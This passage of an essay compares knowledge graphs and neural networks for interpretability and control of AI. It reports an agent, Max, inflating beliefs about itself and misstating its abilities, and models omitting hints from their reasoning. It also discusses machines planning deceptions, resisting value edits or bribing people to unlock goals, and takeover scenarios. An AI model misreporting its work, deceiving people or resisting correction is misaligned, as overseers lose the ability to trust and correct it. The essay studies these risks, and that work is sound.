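The machine can still search the graph as well as before, following R1 and then R2 from G1 to G3, because the search doesn't need names. But without the names, which were all that made the graph readable, a person can no longer tell whether the machine is reasoning about Texas or the theatre.

In a larger graph with many links, though, a reader who already knows the subject well enough to recognise the pattern can work out many of the deleted names. Suppose a graph of the 50 US states links each pair that shares a border, and the states' names are deleted. Maine is the only state that borders exactly one other, so anyone with a map can identify its node. The node linked to it must be New Hampshire, and the reader can continue from there. Alaska and Hawaii border no other state, so nobody could tell their nodes apart.

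Names also matter more in a graph that a language model uses. Zep puts its facts in the prompt as words, so a model that received "R2" in place of "capital" could no longer answer the Dallas question from them. The model has also learned from people's writing roughly what they mean by such words, so McDermott's complaint is weaker against this design than against the programs of his day. But the model's interpretation of each word is in its weights, where people can't simply look it up.

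### Tying names to the world

One reply to McDermott is to connect the nodes to something outside the graph. How to do this is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990. He compared a machine that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *Truly Part of You* similarly argues that someone who has watched a beaver chew a log can recognise another beaver, whatever people call it, while someone who has only heard facts about beavers may not.

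A robot could ground its node for "beaver" in a camera and a program that recognises beavers. People could then test the name by showing the robot a hundred animals and seeing when the node becomes active. However, the program would almost certainly be a neural network. If it also responds to otters, the robot's "beaver" means something like "beaver or otter", and nobody can find that out by reading the graph. Grounding also works less well for "capital", because being a capital doesn't change how a city looks.

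Pei Wang gives another answer in NARS, where the meaning of a term consists of its relations to other terms in the machine's own experience, whether or not the machine has a camera. "Texas" means whatever NARS has learned about Texas, so the meaning changes as it learns. This fits the example of the borders, where the links alone identify Maine. "Texas" can therefore mean different things in two machines, and a person who wants to know what it means in one of them has to study all the links around the node, because the name is only a hint.

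Philosophers have long disagreed about whether relations between symbols are enough for understanding. John Searle argued that a person could follow rules for shuffling Chinese characters and produce sensible replies without understanding Chinese. Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, introduces two essays on this question. In one, Neal Jahren argues that William Rapaport's defence of purely symbolic meaning is circular. In the other, Yorick Wilks makes a similar criticism of McDermott's own work in logic, which Wilks thinks relies too much on networks of inferences.

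To read a machine, people need to know whether it uses the node "Texas" as they expect. That depends on how the node behaves, so they don't have to settle whether anything understands it.

### A million nonsense names

The problem gets worse when the machine creates the nodes itself. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, considers a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The model looks easy to understand, but the same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and room temperature, which both affect their sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work. The model would work exactly the same if its labels were replaced with random strings.

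Wentworth concludes that finding out what an unlabelled node represents is the same problem as finding out what a neuron represents. A node labelled "tree" may not reliably track trees, and checking whether it does takes the same kind of work. He suggests that neural networks have an advantage, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but thought its title went too far. He argued that a system that needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but that if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither can realistically be understood. Another commenter accepted that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network mostly in degree, and wasn't sure the difference was large.

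Mayer (2024), in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, wants to build the more readable kind of system by designing the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of training a network and hoping to understand the result. Byrnes later repeated his argument to Mayer. He said that the project is impractical if people have to type in facts such as "tires are black", and that if the machine learns them, it will end up with a giant structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

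Mayer replied that even this would be progress, because researchers understand so little of the structure inside a neural network. He pointed out that networks can solve simple problems in needlessly obscure ways, and gave the example of modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. To find the time 5 hours after 9 o'clock, an ordinary program adds 9 and 5 and subtracts 12 to get 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had learned to do such sums with angles. On a clock face, its method would look roughly like this:

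- 9 o'clock is at 270° and 5 o'clock is at 150°
- cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5
- the matching calculation for the sine gives 0.87, and both values fit an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock

Both methods are correct, but almost anybody would find the program easier to read. Byrnes answered that this example is unrepresentative, because the program for clock arithmetic has no unlabelled parts. He thought a realistic comparison would be a network with 100 million weights that classifies images against 5 million lines of code with a million nonsense variable names. The code would be only slightly less obscure. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to read it once.

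Mayer's best reply is that code and graphs are discrete structures, so people can prove things about them and simplify them. If a program checks a graph's million rules and finds that none can add a "capital" link, then every such link was typed in or imported, and reasoning can never produce a new one. This proof works even if the link has an uninformative name like R2. If the rules copy every link of node G7 to node G9 and vice versa, a program can also shrink the graph by merging the two nodes, without losing any information.

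Byrnes doubts that this goes far enough. He argues that nobody can prove what a machine will do in the real world, because the real world isn't written down in the proof system. He also expects simplification only to turn something "even more inscrutable" into something "inscrutable", because the visual world is complicated and any program that handles it well must be complicated too.

Byrnes seems right about understanding a whole machine. But people often want to understand a single conclusion, and a graph makes that easier even when its variables have no meaningful names. In a graph with a million nonsense variables, an investigator can still find the exact three records that led to an answer and then work out what they mean. A network with 100 million weights usually offers no such short list. The difference is one of degree, since an answer from a graph might depend on 10,000 records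 instead of three. Mayer's hope that a learned graph would take simple shapes is also untested, because he describes a research project rather than a finished system.

### Knowing the facts but not the answer

Even someone who understood every record might not be able to predict what the machine will do, because many of its beliefs aren't stored. Woods discusses a program that stored only parents and their children, and answered questions about uncles by looking for the brothers of a parent. A reader who searched its graph for "uncle" would find nothing. Woods explains that a machine can't store every such conclusion in advance, because their number is effectively infinite.

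The reader therefore has to know which inferences the program will run. This is easy for the three-line query about Dallas, which always checks every match. It is much harder when a machine has limited time. Suppose a graph contains the general rule that a state's legislature has two chambers, along with the exception for Nebraska. On each cycle, the program picks one belief to consider, and its current priorities give the exception a 1% chance. If it answers after 100 cycles, the chance that it has found the exception is:

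1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A person who has read both records and knows that the exception should win still can't predict the answer with much confidence. The machine will probably answer "one chamber", but 37% of the time it will answer "two". If it has recently been working on Nebraska, the priority might rise to 5%, which would raise the chance of finding the exception to over 99%. Good predictions require knowing the priorities as well as the facts, and the priorities change with everything the machine does.

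This creates a trade-off with speed. If a neural network chooses the next step to save time, people can read all the facts and rules and still not know which ones the machine will use. They can read the derivation afterwards, but it may then be too late to intervene.

Even then, people check steps much more slowly than a program can make them. A person who spends 30 seconds on each step can check 960 in an eight-hour day. A program that makes a million inferences a second makes 960 in about a millisecond. People would have to check a small sample or rely on another program to find the steps that matter.

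People can also predict a machine without reading its graph, by running a copy on the same question. For a machine in a changing world, this test is reliable only to the extent that it resembles the real situation, but it works equally well for neural networks. Reading the graph is useful for prediction only if people learn something from it that they couldn't learn from such tests.

### Seven beliefs about itself

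A machine's beliefs may reveal little even when people can read them. Goertzel reports that Patrick Hammer asked Max, an OmegaClaw agent, to audit its beliefs about itself. Max recorded seven, apparently as honestly as it could, but five turned out to be inflated when a colleague named Kevin challenged them.

Anyone could read the records, but someone had to compare them with what Max actually did to find out which were false. In a smaller example from the same conversation, Max told Goertzel that it couldn't open links to Google Drive, then found that it could when he pressed it. Anyone who had relied on its description of its own abilities would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

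Max's explanation was that its beliefs sit in separate contexts, and that no single context contained enough information to expose the exaggeration. It proposed audits that run on a schedule and compare contexts with one another, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. Goertzel added this to a mathematical paper he had written with the help of several language models. The new result limits the total amount of dishonesty, H, and has roughly this form:

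H ≤ C / (λθ − B)

Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden defects that the audits find, B reflects the cost of honest repairs, and C collects the remaining terms. If θ is zero, the formula gives no limit however large the penalty is, because a penalty can't deter a fault that nobody detects.

But the account gives different figures for the incident. Max first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only Kevin's challenge had caught them. Later it wrote that Kevin had caught two of the seven, and used this to estimate θ as 2/7. Goertzel repeats both figures without explaining the difference. It matters a great deal, as the results show with C = 1, λ = 10 and B = 1:

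| What happened | θ | Limit on H |
|---|---|---|
| Max's estimate, 2 of 7 beliefs | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Kevin caught 2 of 5 inflated beliefs | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Kevin caught all 5 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Max's own estimate also seems to use the wrong total, because θ is a share of the defects, not of all the beliefs. Scheduled outside audits are still a sensible idea, and companies use them for their accounts. But the evidence is a developer's anecdote about seven beliefs in his own system, with no published record of what they were.

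The design also uses the names "AuditTask", "ContextBridge" and "CollisionToken". Goertzel is impressed that Max could match these to parts of its own code, which he describes as symbol grounding. McDermott would advise renaming "AuditTask" to G0034 and then measuring how many false beliefs the renamed task finds.

### What people can read in a neural network

Researchers can now sometimes find the intermediate step in a neural network's answer and change it, as the traced Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. McDermott's objection also applies to the labels on such a trace, because researchers chose the word "Texas" after looking at when the features were active. But they also tested the label by swapping in the features for California, and the result is good evidence that the label describes what the features do on that question.

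The method works well on only a minority of prompts, and each trace covers just one prompt, whereas a logic program can list its steps for every answer it derives. But a trace can reveal knowledge that no designer recorded, while the program's list of steps can't show anything that happens in a language model outside the graph.

Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than a network's features or a large graph, and people can read it before the machine acts. But it often omits something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

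Results from GPT-6 Astra suggest that readability can also conflict with performance. Its short notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games were fairly easy to understand, but it scored far higher when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning. Designers who want the highest score therefore have a strong reason to keep that reasoning, even though the notes alone would be easier to follow.

### How to compare the two fairly

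Supporters of graphs often compare a small human-written graph with a huge learned network, which makes the graph look better than it should. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that a logical or probabilistic system that solves the same problems as a network would have to be learned too.

A fair experiment could start with a simple simulated world of towns, roads, families and jobs. Researchers would train a neural network on descriptions of this world and have a second program learn a graph from them. The two systems would have to be about equally good at answering questions. The researchers would also plant some false beliefs, such as the wrong capital for a region, and some odd behaviour, such as giving one family worse advice than the others.

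Teams of investigators would then have a week to predict how each machine will answer 200 new questions and to find what the researchers planted. All of them could use the same language model as an assistant. The teams would see different things:

- only the machine's past questions and answers
- the network's weights, with the best tools for tracing features
- the graph with the names its learning program produced
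- the graph with random names
- the graph with its names and the priorities that guide its search

The first group is needed to show how much people can predict without looking inside the machine. If those teams get 70% of the predictions right and the teams with a named graph get 80%, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so 200 questions would be just enough to detect it. Comparing graphs with real and random names would measure how much of the graph's readability comes from its labels. The researchers could also run a version in which they secretly swap a few of the names. If investigators then did worse than with random names, McDermott's warning would apply to learned graphs too.

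The experiment should also increase the size of the world in steps, from a thousand facts to a million and beyond. The graph will probably have a large advantage at a thousand. Byrnes's argument implies that this advantage will shrink as both systems become too large to understand, while Mayer's implies that proofs and simplification will preserve much of it. The main obstacle is finding a graph-learning program that can match a neural network in the larger worlds.

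## Whether people can correct and control a machine through its graph

Finding a mistake in a machine's graph is useful only if people can then fix it. Changing one link is easy, but the machine also has to remove any conclusions it derived from the old link. Changing the machine's goals is harder still, because a goal can keep the same name while its meaning changes.

### Moving the capital of Texas

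Suppose Texas moves its capital to Houston and an editor replaces the link to Austin. A truth-maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores the reasons for each statement, so it can find and revise the conclusions that relied on the old link.

| Statement | Reasons on record | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas is Austin | an editor entered it | withdrawn |
| The capital of the state that contains Dallas is Austin | the capital link, and Dallas is in Texas | withdrawn |
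| The governor of Texas works in Austin | the capital link, and governors work in the capital | withdrawn |
| Ann should drive to Austin to meet the governor | the governor works in Austin | withdrawn |
| Austin is in Texas | the capital link, and separately an atlas | kept |

The program starts at the changed link and works outward, withdrawing each statement that has no valid reason left. It keeps "Austin is in Texas" because the atlas still supports it. The program then applies its rules to the new link and derives that Ann should drive to Houston.

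The program has to check for circular reasons. Suppose the graph records that the governor works in Austin because the governor's office is there, and that the office is there because the governor works there. If the program only checked that each statement had some reason, it would keep both indefinitely. It therefore keeps only statements that it can trace back to something an editor or a sensor supplied.

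If the editor adds Houston but forgets to remove Austin, the two capital links together contradict the rule that a state has one capital. The program can trace the conflict to the links and the rule, but the logic doesn't show which of the three is wrong. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, so a program can reason about both Austin and Houston without choosing between them. The drawback is that 20 uncertain assumptions can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million.

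This is the clearest advantage of an explicit graph, but it applies only to conclusions whose reasons are recorded. A rule that Soar compiled earlier, or a neural network trained on the old graph, may still lead to Austin. Truth maintenance also spreads a bad correction as efficiently as a good one. If Ann can edit the graph, her mistake about Houston will reach every conclusion in the table, so control of the machine depends on who has permission to edit.

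### Editing weights

Researchers can also try to change a fact inside a language model. One well-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a layer of the network as a memory. The layer multiplies an input vector k by a table of weights W to produce an output. To make the input for Texas, k\*, produce a new output v\* that leads to "Houston", the simplest edit is:

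W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. But the outputs for other inputs change too, in proportion to how much those inputs resemble k\*. If k\* is (1, 0) and another input is (0.6, 0.8), the output for the second input changes by 60% as much. ROME uses statistics about the model's usual inputs to reduce these unintended changes.

Even a clean edit to one fact may not change the other facts that follow from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits. For example, a model edited to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also give Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. The editing methods often failed to make such changes consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

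MQuAKE, a test that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published the same year, consists of multi-hop questions whose answers depend on edited facts. When a method called MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, 97.4% of the edits succeeded. But the edited model answered only 8.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly, while the original model scored 43.4% when tested on the original facts. When the edited model wrote out its reasoning, its score rose only to 12.3%. Other researchers later found many faulty questions and answers in MQuAKE, so the exact figures are less certain, but the gap is very large.

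Later work casts doubt on the direct edits as well. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested edited models on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with over 96% in earlier tests. Those tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer as it responded. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 edits in a row, which is very few for a machine that must stay current for years.

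The Dallas example traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests one reason why the consequences of an edit don't follow. Part of the model's answer came through a path that bypassed "Texas", so an edit to what the model recalls about Texas could leave that path intact. A graph can contain shortcuts too, but a program can list them if the reasons for them are recorded.

Defenders of learned weights can reply that nobody has to edit them. Zhong and colleagues got much better results by keeping the new facts in an external memory and having the model break each question into steps. That supports keeping facts in a separate store, but the store could be a plain list instead of a graph.

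### When the model disagrees with its graph

Correcting a graph memory changes the model's prompt but not the knowledge in its weights. If the graph gives Houston as the answer and the weights strongly favour Austin, the model may give either.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured how often language models adopt a document's answer over their own when the two conflict. They asked six leading models more than 1,200 questions and supplied documents with altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one over 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the false answer was far from the truth, and more likely when they had low confidence in their original answer.

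This weakens control in two ways. A model that follows the prompt will accept a forged record, while one that relies on its weights may ignore a real correction. The second model is especially likely to ignore a surprising correction, because it looks like an error. For example, a model trained on thousands of documents that name Austin as the capital of Texas would assign a very low probability to a true report that the capital had moved.

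Designers can reduce the problem by having an ordinary program answer simple questions straight from the graph, or check the model's answer against it. Neither works for an open-ended request such as planning Ann's week, where the model may rely on a hundred facts without listing them. The graph gives people the most control over facts that the weights don't contain, like Ann's new address.

### Goals that survive self-modification

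Hyperon's designers want some goals to be explicit items in the Atomspace. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, programmers can supply the top-level goals, or the machine can form its own from new concepts and its allocation of attention. The designers expect to combine the two approaches. The machine then infers subgoals. For example, if the goal is to get Ann to a meeting with the governor, it can infer that it should find out where the governor works.

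Storing goals this way lets people read and edit them, but Hyperon is meant to rewrite itself, including its goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, rejects locking the goals. He expects the adaptable parts of an advanced machine to find ways around the locked ones, or the machine to persuade or bribe someone to unlock them. He also doubts that a second AI would guard the goals well unless its own motives were sound.

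His alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how goals may change. At regular intervals of length N, the machine compares its latest change of goals with the one before:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

G(t) is the set of goals at time t, d measures how different two sets are, and c is a number below 1. With c = 0.5, each change must be less than half the size of the last. If the first change is 8 units, the next ones are below 4, 2 and 1, and so on, and the total stays below:

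8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 units

With c = 0.9, the limit on the total is 80 units. The goals settle, but possibly far from where they started.

Goertzel expects the changes to become small without reaching zero, because outside events will keep disturbing the goals. He compares this to a damped spring that never quite stops shaking, and argues that the metagoal prevents unlimited drift. The formula doesn't support that argument, because it limits only the size of each change and contains nothing that pulls the goals back towards the original. If the changes settle at 0.2 units each and go in random directions, the goals will typically be about 0.2 × √10,000 = 20 units away after 10,000 steps, and will still be drifting.

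He also argues that two versions of the machine with different goals should become more alike, but the metagoal doesn't guarantee this. Suppose they start 100 units apart, and each obeys the metagoal by making a first change of 1 unit and each later change half the size of the one before. Each moves less than 2 units in total, so they stay more than 96 units apart. The metagoal might help to preserve good goals, but people have to get them right first, because it would preserve a harmful goal just as well.

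Goertzel calls his argument only partly formal, says he isn't looking for absolute guarantees, and lists seven ways it could fail. For example, the machine may put too little effort into the metagoal, later self-modifications may bypass it, or d may leave out something important. The last is a particular danger in a graph. Suppose the goal is "help people", and the machine gradually changes what it links to "people". If d compares only the stored goals, it will show no change, even though the machine may start helping very different things.

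He also offers versions in which the goals keep evolving at a controlled pace, or in which the metagoal itself can change. He suggests trying the idea on today's early systems, but the paper reports no such experiment. A useful test would give a simple agent a goal, let it revise its own code thousands of times, and measure changes in both its behaviour and its stored goals.

### Marking a concept as desirable

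Steven Byrnes starts from a machine that learns its own concepts, without labels, and plans by imagining what would happen. A learned value function scores each thought, and the machine pursues the plans that score well. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, proposes to edit those scores:

1. Train the machine until it has learned a concept such as "human flourishing".
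2. Find the internal pattern for that concept, perhaps by noting what becomes active when somebody in a video says the words.
3. Check by other means that the pattern really represents the concept.
4. Give that pattern a very high value, and let the values of everything else fade.

Byrnes roughly models the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose the pattern taken to represent "human flourishing" has a value of 10 and everything else has 0. If that pattern makes up half of the thought "build a clinic", the thought scores 5. But if the pattern actually represents people saying the words "human flourishing", a plan to film people saying them may score 9. A labelled graph would make it easier to find a pattern that might represent human flourishing, although somebody would still have to check that the label fits.

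Byrnes thinks a machine that valued the right concept would protect that concept. He compares the machine to a person who loves the moon. That person wouldn't choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that choice by their current values, which are about the real moon.

A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning protects mistaken values. Someone who has always taken the paper circle for the moon would see switching to a distant rock they can't protect as a loss by their own values. People often defend shallow versions of what they care about, for example by avoiding every conflict in the name of harmony. This is a serious obstacle to correcting a machine, because it would judge a proposed change to its values by the values that need changing. Byrnes's plan therefore relies on a period when the machine already understands the concept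 but can't yet resist the edit.

His main worry is that as the machine learns more and considers options nobody has faced before, the things it used to group under one concept may no longer belong together. The 2006 redefinition of "planet" is a harmless example, since a machine built to value planets would have had to decide whether it still valued Pluto. "Human flourishing" could split into separate concepts in the same way if people could redesign their own minds. Researchers call this problem concept extrapolation, and the plan has no way to control how the machine resolves it.

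Freezing the machine's desires early doesn't solve this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains that limiting later updates can help stop a machine from learning to satisfy the wording of its task but not the purpose. But it leaves the outcome dependent on the order in which the machine learned things, and makes concept extrapolation a bigger problem. By the end of 2025 he was less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) writes that the plan has "severe issues" and clashes with continuous learning. He has the same low opinion of his other main idea, giving machines something like human social instincts.

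*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more favourable. It considers Byrnes's plan one of the two most specific and practical proposals available, but accepts that it is untested. In both Hyperon and Byrnes's machine, people can mark an item in the graph as a goal, but they can't fix what that item will mean after the machine has learned a great deal more.

### Removing the concept of manipulation

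Mayer, who wants to design readable algorithms of intelligence, suggests limiting the concepts a machine can use. If designers knew how the machine stored concepts, a program could work out the minimum set needed for each task and give the machine only that set. A machine that designs solar cells might then have no access to concepts for manipulating people, even if its full world-model contained them.

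Byrnes replies that a capable machine will find such concepts useful for almost any task. Designing a better solar cell, for example, requires experiments, which need money and equipment that people control. He adds that a program that can learn about cars by watching a street will learn about people the same way, and one that can figure out how an engine works can also figure out human psychology.

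The Dallas graph shows how little it helps to delete a word. Suppose designers remove every node and link named "deceive" or "manipulate", but these three rules remain:

- if somebody Ann trusts tells her something, she believes it
- if Ann believes that a city is the capital, she goes there to meet the governor
- if Ann is in Houston, she can't attend a meeting in Austin

A machine with the goal of making Ann miss the meeting can combine these rules to plan a deception, telling her that the capital is Houston, even though its graph has no node for deception. Removing the rules would prevent this, but the machine needs the same rules to give Ann honest directions. Byrnes argues more generally that the difference between advising people and manipulating them is crucial and has little to do with the format of the world-model.

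Mayer also suggests limiting how many steps ahead a machine can search, which is easier to understand than restricting a neural network's computing power. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs. The plan to mislead Ann takes three steps and an honest plan to move the meeting might take five, so a limit of four would block only the honest one.

Removing narrower knowledge looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to reteach them the material for up to 10,000 steps of further training, and their other abilities didn't measurably suffer. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

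Details about particular pathogens appear in a small share of documents, and most tasks don't require them, but knowledge of how people respond to what they hear appears in nearly every novel, conversation and news report. Mayer's proposal could therefore work for a machine that does one technical job and has no contact with people, though such a machine would be much more limited than a general assistant.

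### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a machine's actions will be safe. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a research programme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their programme, a world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the machine's actions satisfy the specification according to the model.

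A neural network can suggest a plan together with a proof, and a much simpler program can check the proof and block any plan whose proof fails, so nobody has to understand the network itself. A graph seems a natural format for the world model because people can inspect each rule in it.

Suppose a delivery robot must never drive onto a flooded road. The graph has a link for each road and marks the flooded ones, and the verifier approves a route only if none of its links is marked. It is easy to prove that a route meets this condition. But if a road flooded ten minutes ago and the graph doesn't record it yet, the robot could drive into the water even though the proof for its route is valid. The model can also leave out something nobody thought to include, such as other drivers swerving to avoid the robot.

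The effect on the guarantee is simple to calculate:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model is wrong)

If the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million per trip, but the model is wrong on one trip in a thousand, the combined limit on the chance of harm is about one in a thousand per trip. A better proof would barely change that figure, so nearly all further effort should go into improving the model.

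Supporters of the programme know this. A cautious world model can cover many possibilities, for example by treating any road near a river as possibly flooded after rain. The machine can also watch for events the model doesn't allow and switch to a safe backup when one occurs. This suits a power grid or a factory, where engineers understand the equipment and can define a safe state. The approach is much harder to apply to a general machine that advises people, because the model would have to cover how they react and the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm.

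Since 2024, the British research agency ARIA has backed a related programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Programs such as AlphaProof have meanwhile made machine-written proofs far more practical. But proofs were the easiest of the three parts to improve, because software can check them. There is no comparable way to check a world model of human society, and no general-purpose machine has a guarantee of this kind. Goertzel doesn't promise one for Hyperon, and in *OpenCog Hyperon* he considers strong guarantees about the consequences of such a technology unlikely.

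### Common hardware

Control also depends on how many people can run the machine. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) examine how governments could use computing power to oversee AI. Large data centres are easy to find, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can monitor this hardware or restrict who gets it. It can't use this method to oversee a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

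Byrnes objected to Mayer's project on the grounds that once the program existed, a huge number of people could run it, and some would give it dangerous goals or fail to control it. He argues that a machine built on a real understanding of intelligence would need far less computing power than a language model, probably by orders of magnitude. He thinks a general intelligence could run on a single consumer graphics card, and people own tens of millions of those.

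Such a machine would also learn from fewer examples, which Byrnes expects would make progress more sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. People would have almost no experience of mediocre general machines before they faced a superhuman one. In his view, a slightly more readable world-model does not come close to outweighing these risks. Mayer agreed about the danger and proposed keeping the program secret, which would require one team to prevent every leak.

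Goertzel argues that Hyperon's learning methods can run on networks of ordinary computers instead of large data centres, so no single company or government would have to own Hyperon. He sees this as an advantage because he thinks a good outcome is less likely if a small group controls the first powerful machines. In his view, companies ultimately serve their shareholders, governments serve their own power, and both can hide what they are doing.

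Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, makes this part of a longer argument against two large AI companies. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, with ways to verify that everyone has stopped. OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and strengthen its defences. Goertzel replies that a pause can be verified only if advanced AI needs huge data centres, and that whatever the leader builds will soon spread to everyone else. If so, people can't stop general intelligence from spreading, and should ask which design would be safest once it has spread.

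His answer is Hyperon running on a public network, for these reasons:

- People can query its Atomspace and read its chains of inference, so many independent observers can look for trouble.
- Somebody who copies the code doesn't get the live network, with its constantly updated knowledge and thousands of cooperating agents.
- The network improves faster as more people join, so a stolen copy falls further behind.
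- The participants govern it together, under rules that limit what any majority can do.

Much depends on the claim about copies. Suppose the network becomes 10% more capable each month, and a stolen copy improves by 5% a month. After a year the network is well ahead, at 3.1 times its original level compared with 1.8 times for the copy. If 1.5 times the original level is enough to design a deadly virus, the network reaches that level in the fifth month and the copy in the ninth. The lead leaves four months to prepare a defence, after which the copy is as dangerous as if there had been no lead.

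Goertzel concedes this weakness. He gives the example of a group that needs only a tenth of the network's general intelligence to make a biological weapon. He also accepts that a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and that rich participants could take over a system in which votes depend on money. He promises a cryptographic technique to make the network harder to copy.

A machine that runs on a public network is also harder to stop quickly. A company that finds a dangerous goal in a machine it owns can turn the machine off that day. When nobody owns the network, its openness lets everyone find the goal, but thousands of operators would have to agree to remove it, and the machine would keep running while they discussed it.

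Goertzel is also optimistic because a superintelligence might come to value compassion even if it started out nasty. He told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had tried but not quite managed to convince himself of this.

Neither side has yet tested its assumptions about hardware. Hyperon has not produced a general intelligence on any computer, and OmegaClaw relies on a language model, the most capable versions of which run in large data centres. Byrnes and Goertzel agree that governments would lose an important means of control if somebody built a general machine that ran on ordinary computers. Byrnes expects somebody to discover such a design eventually. They disagree about whether to hurry. Byrnes sees each year without the design as more time to work out how to give a machine safe goals, while Goertzel would rather have an open version running before a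 company or an army builds a closed one.
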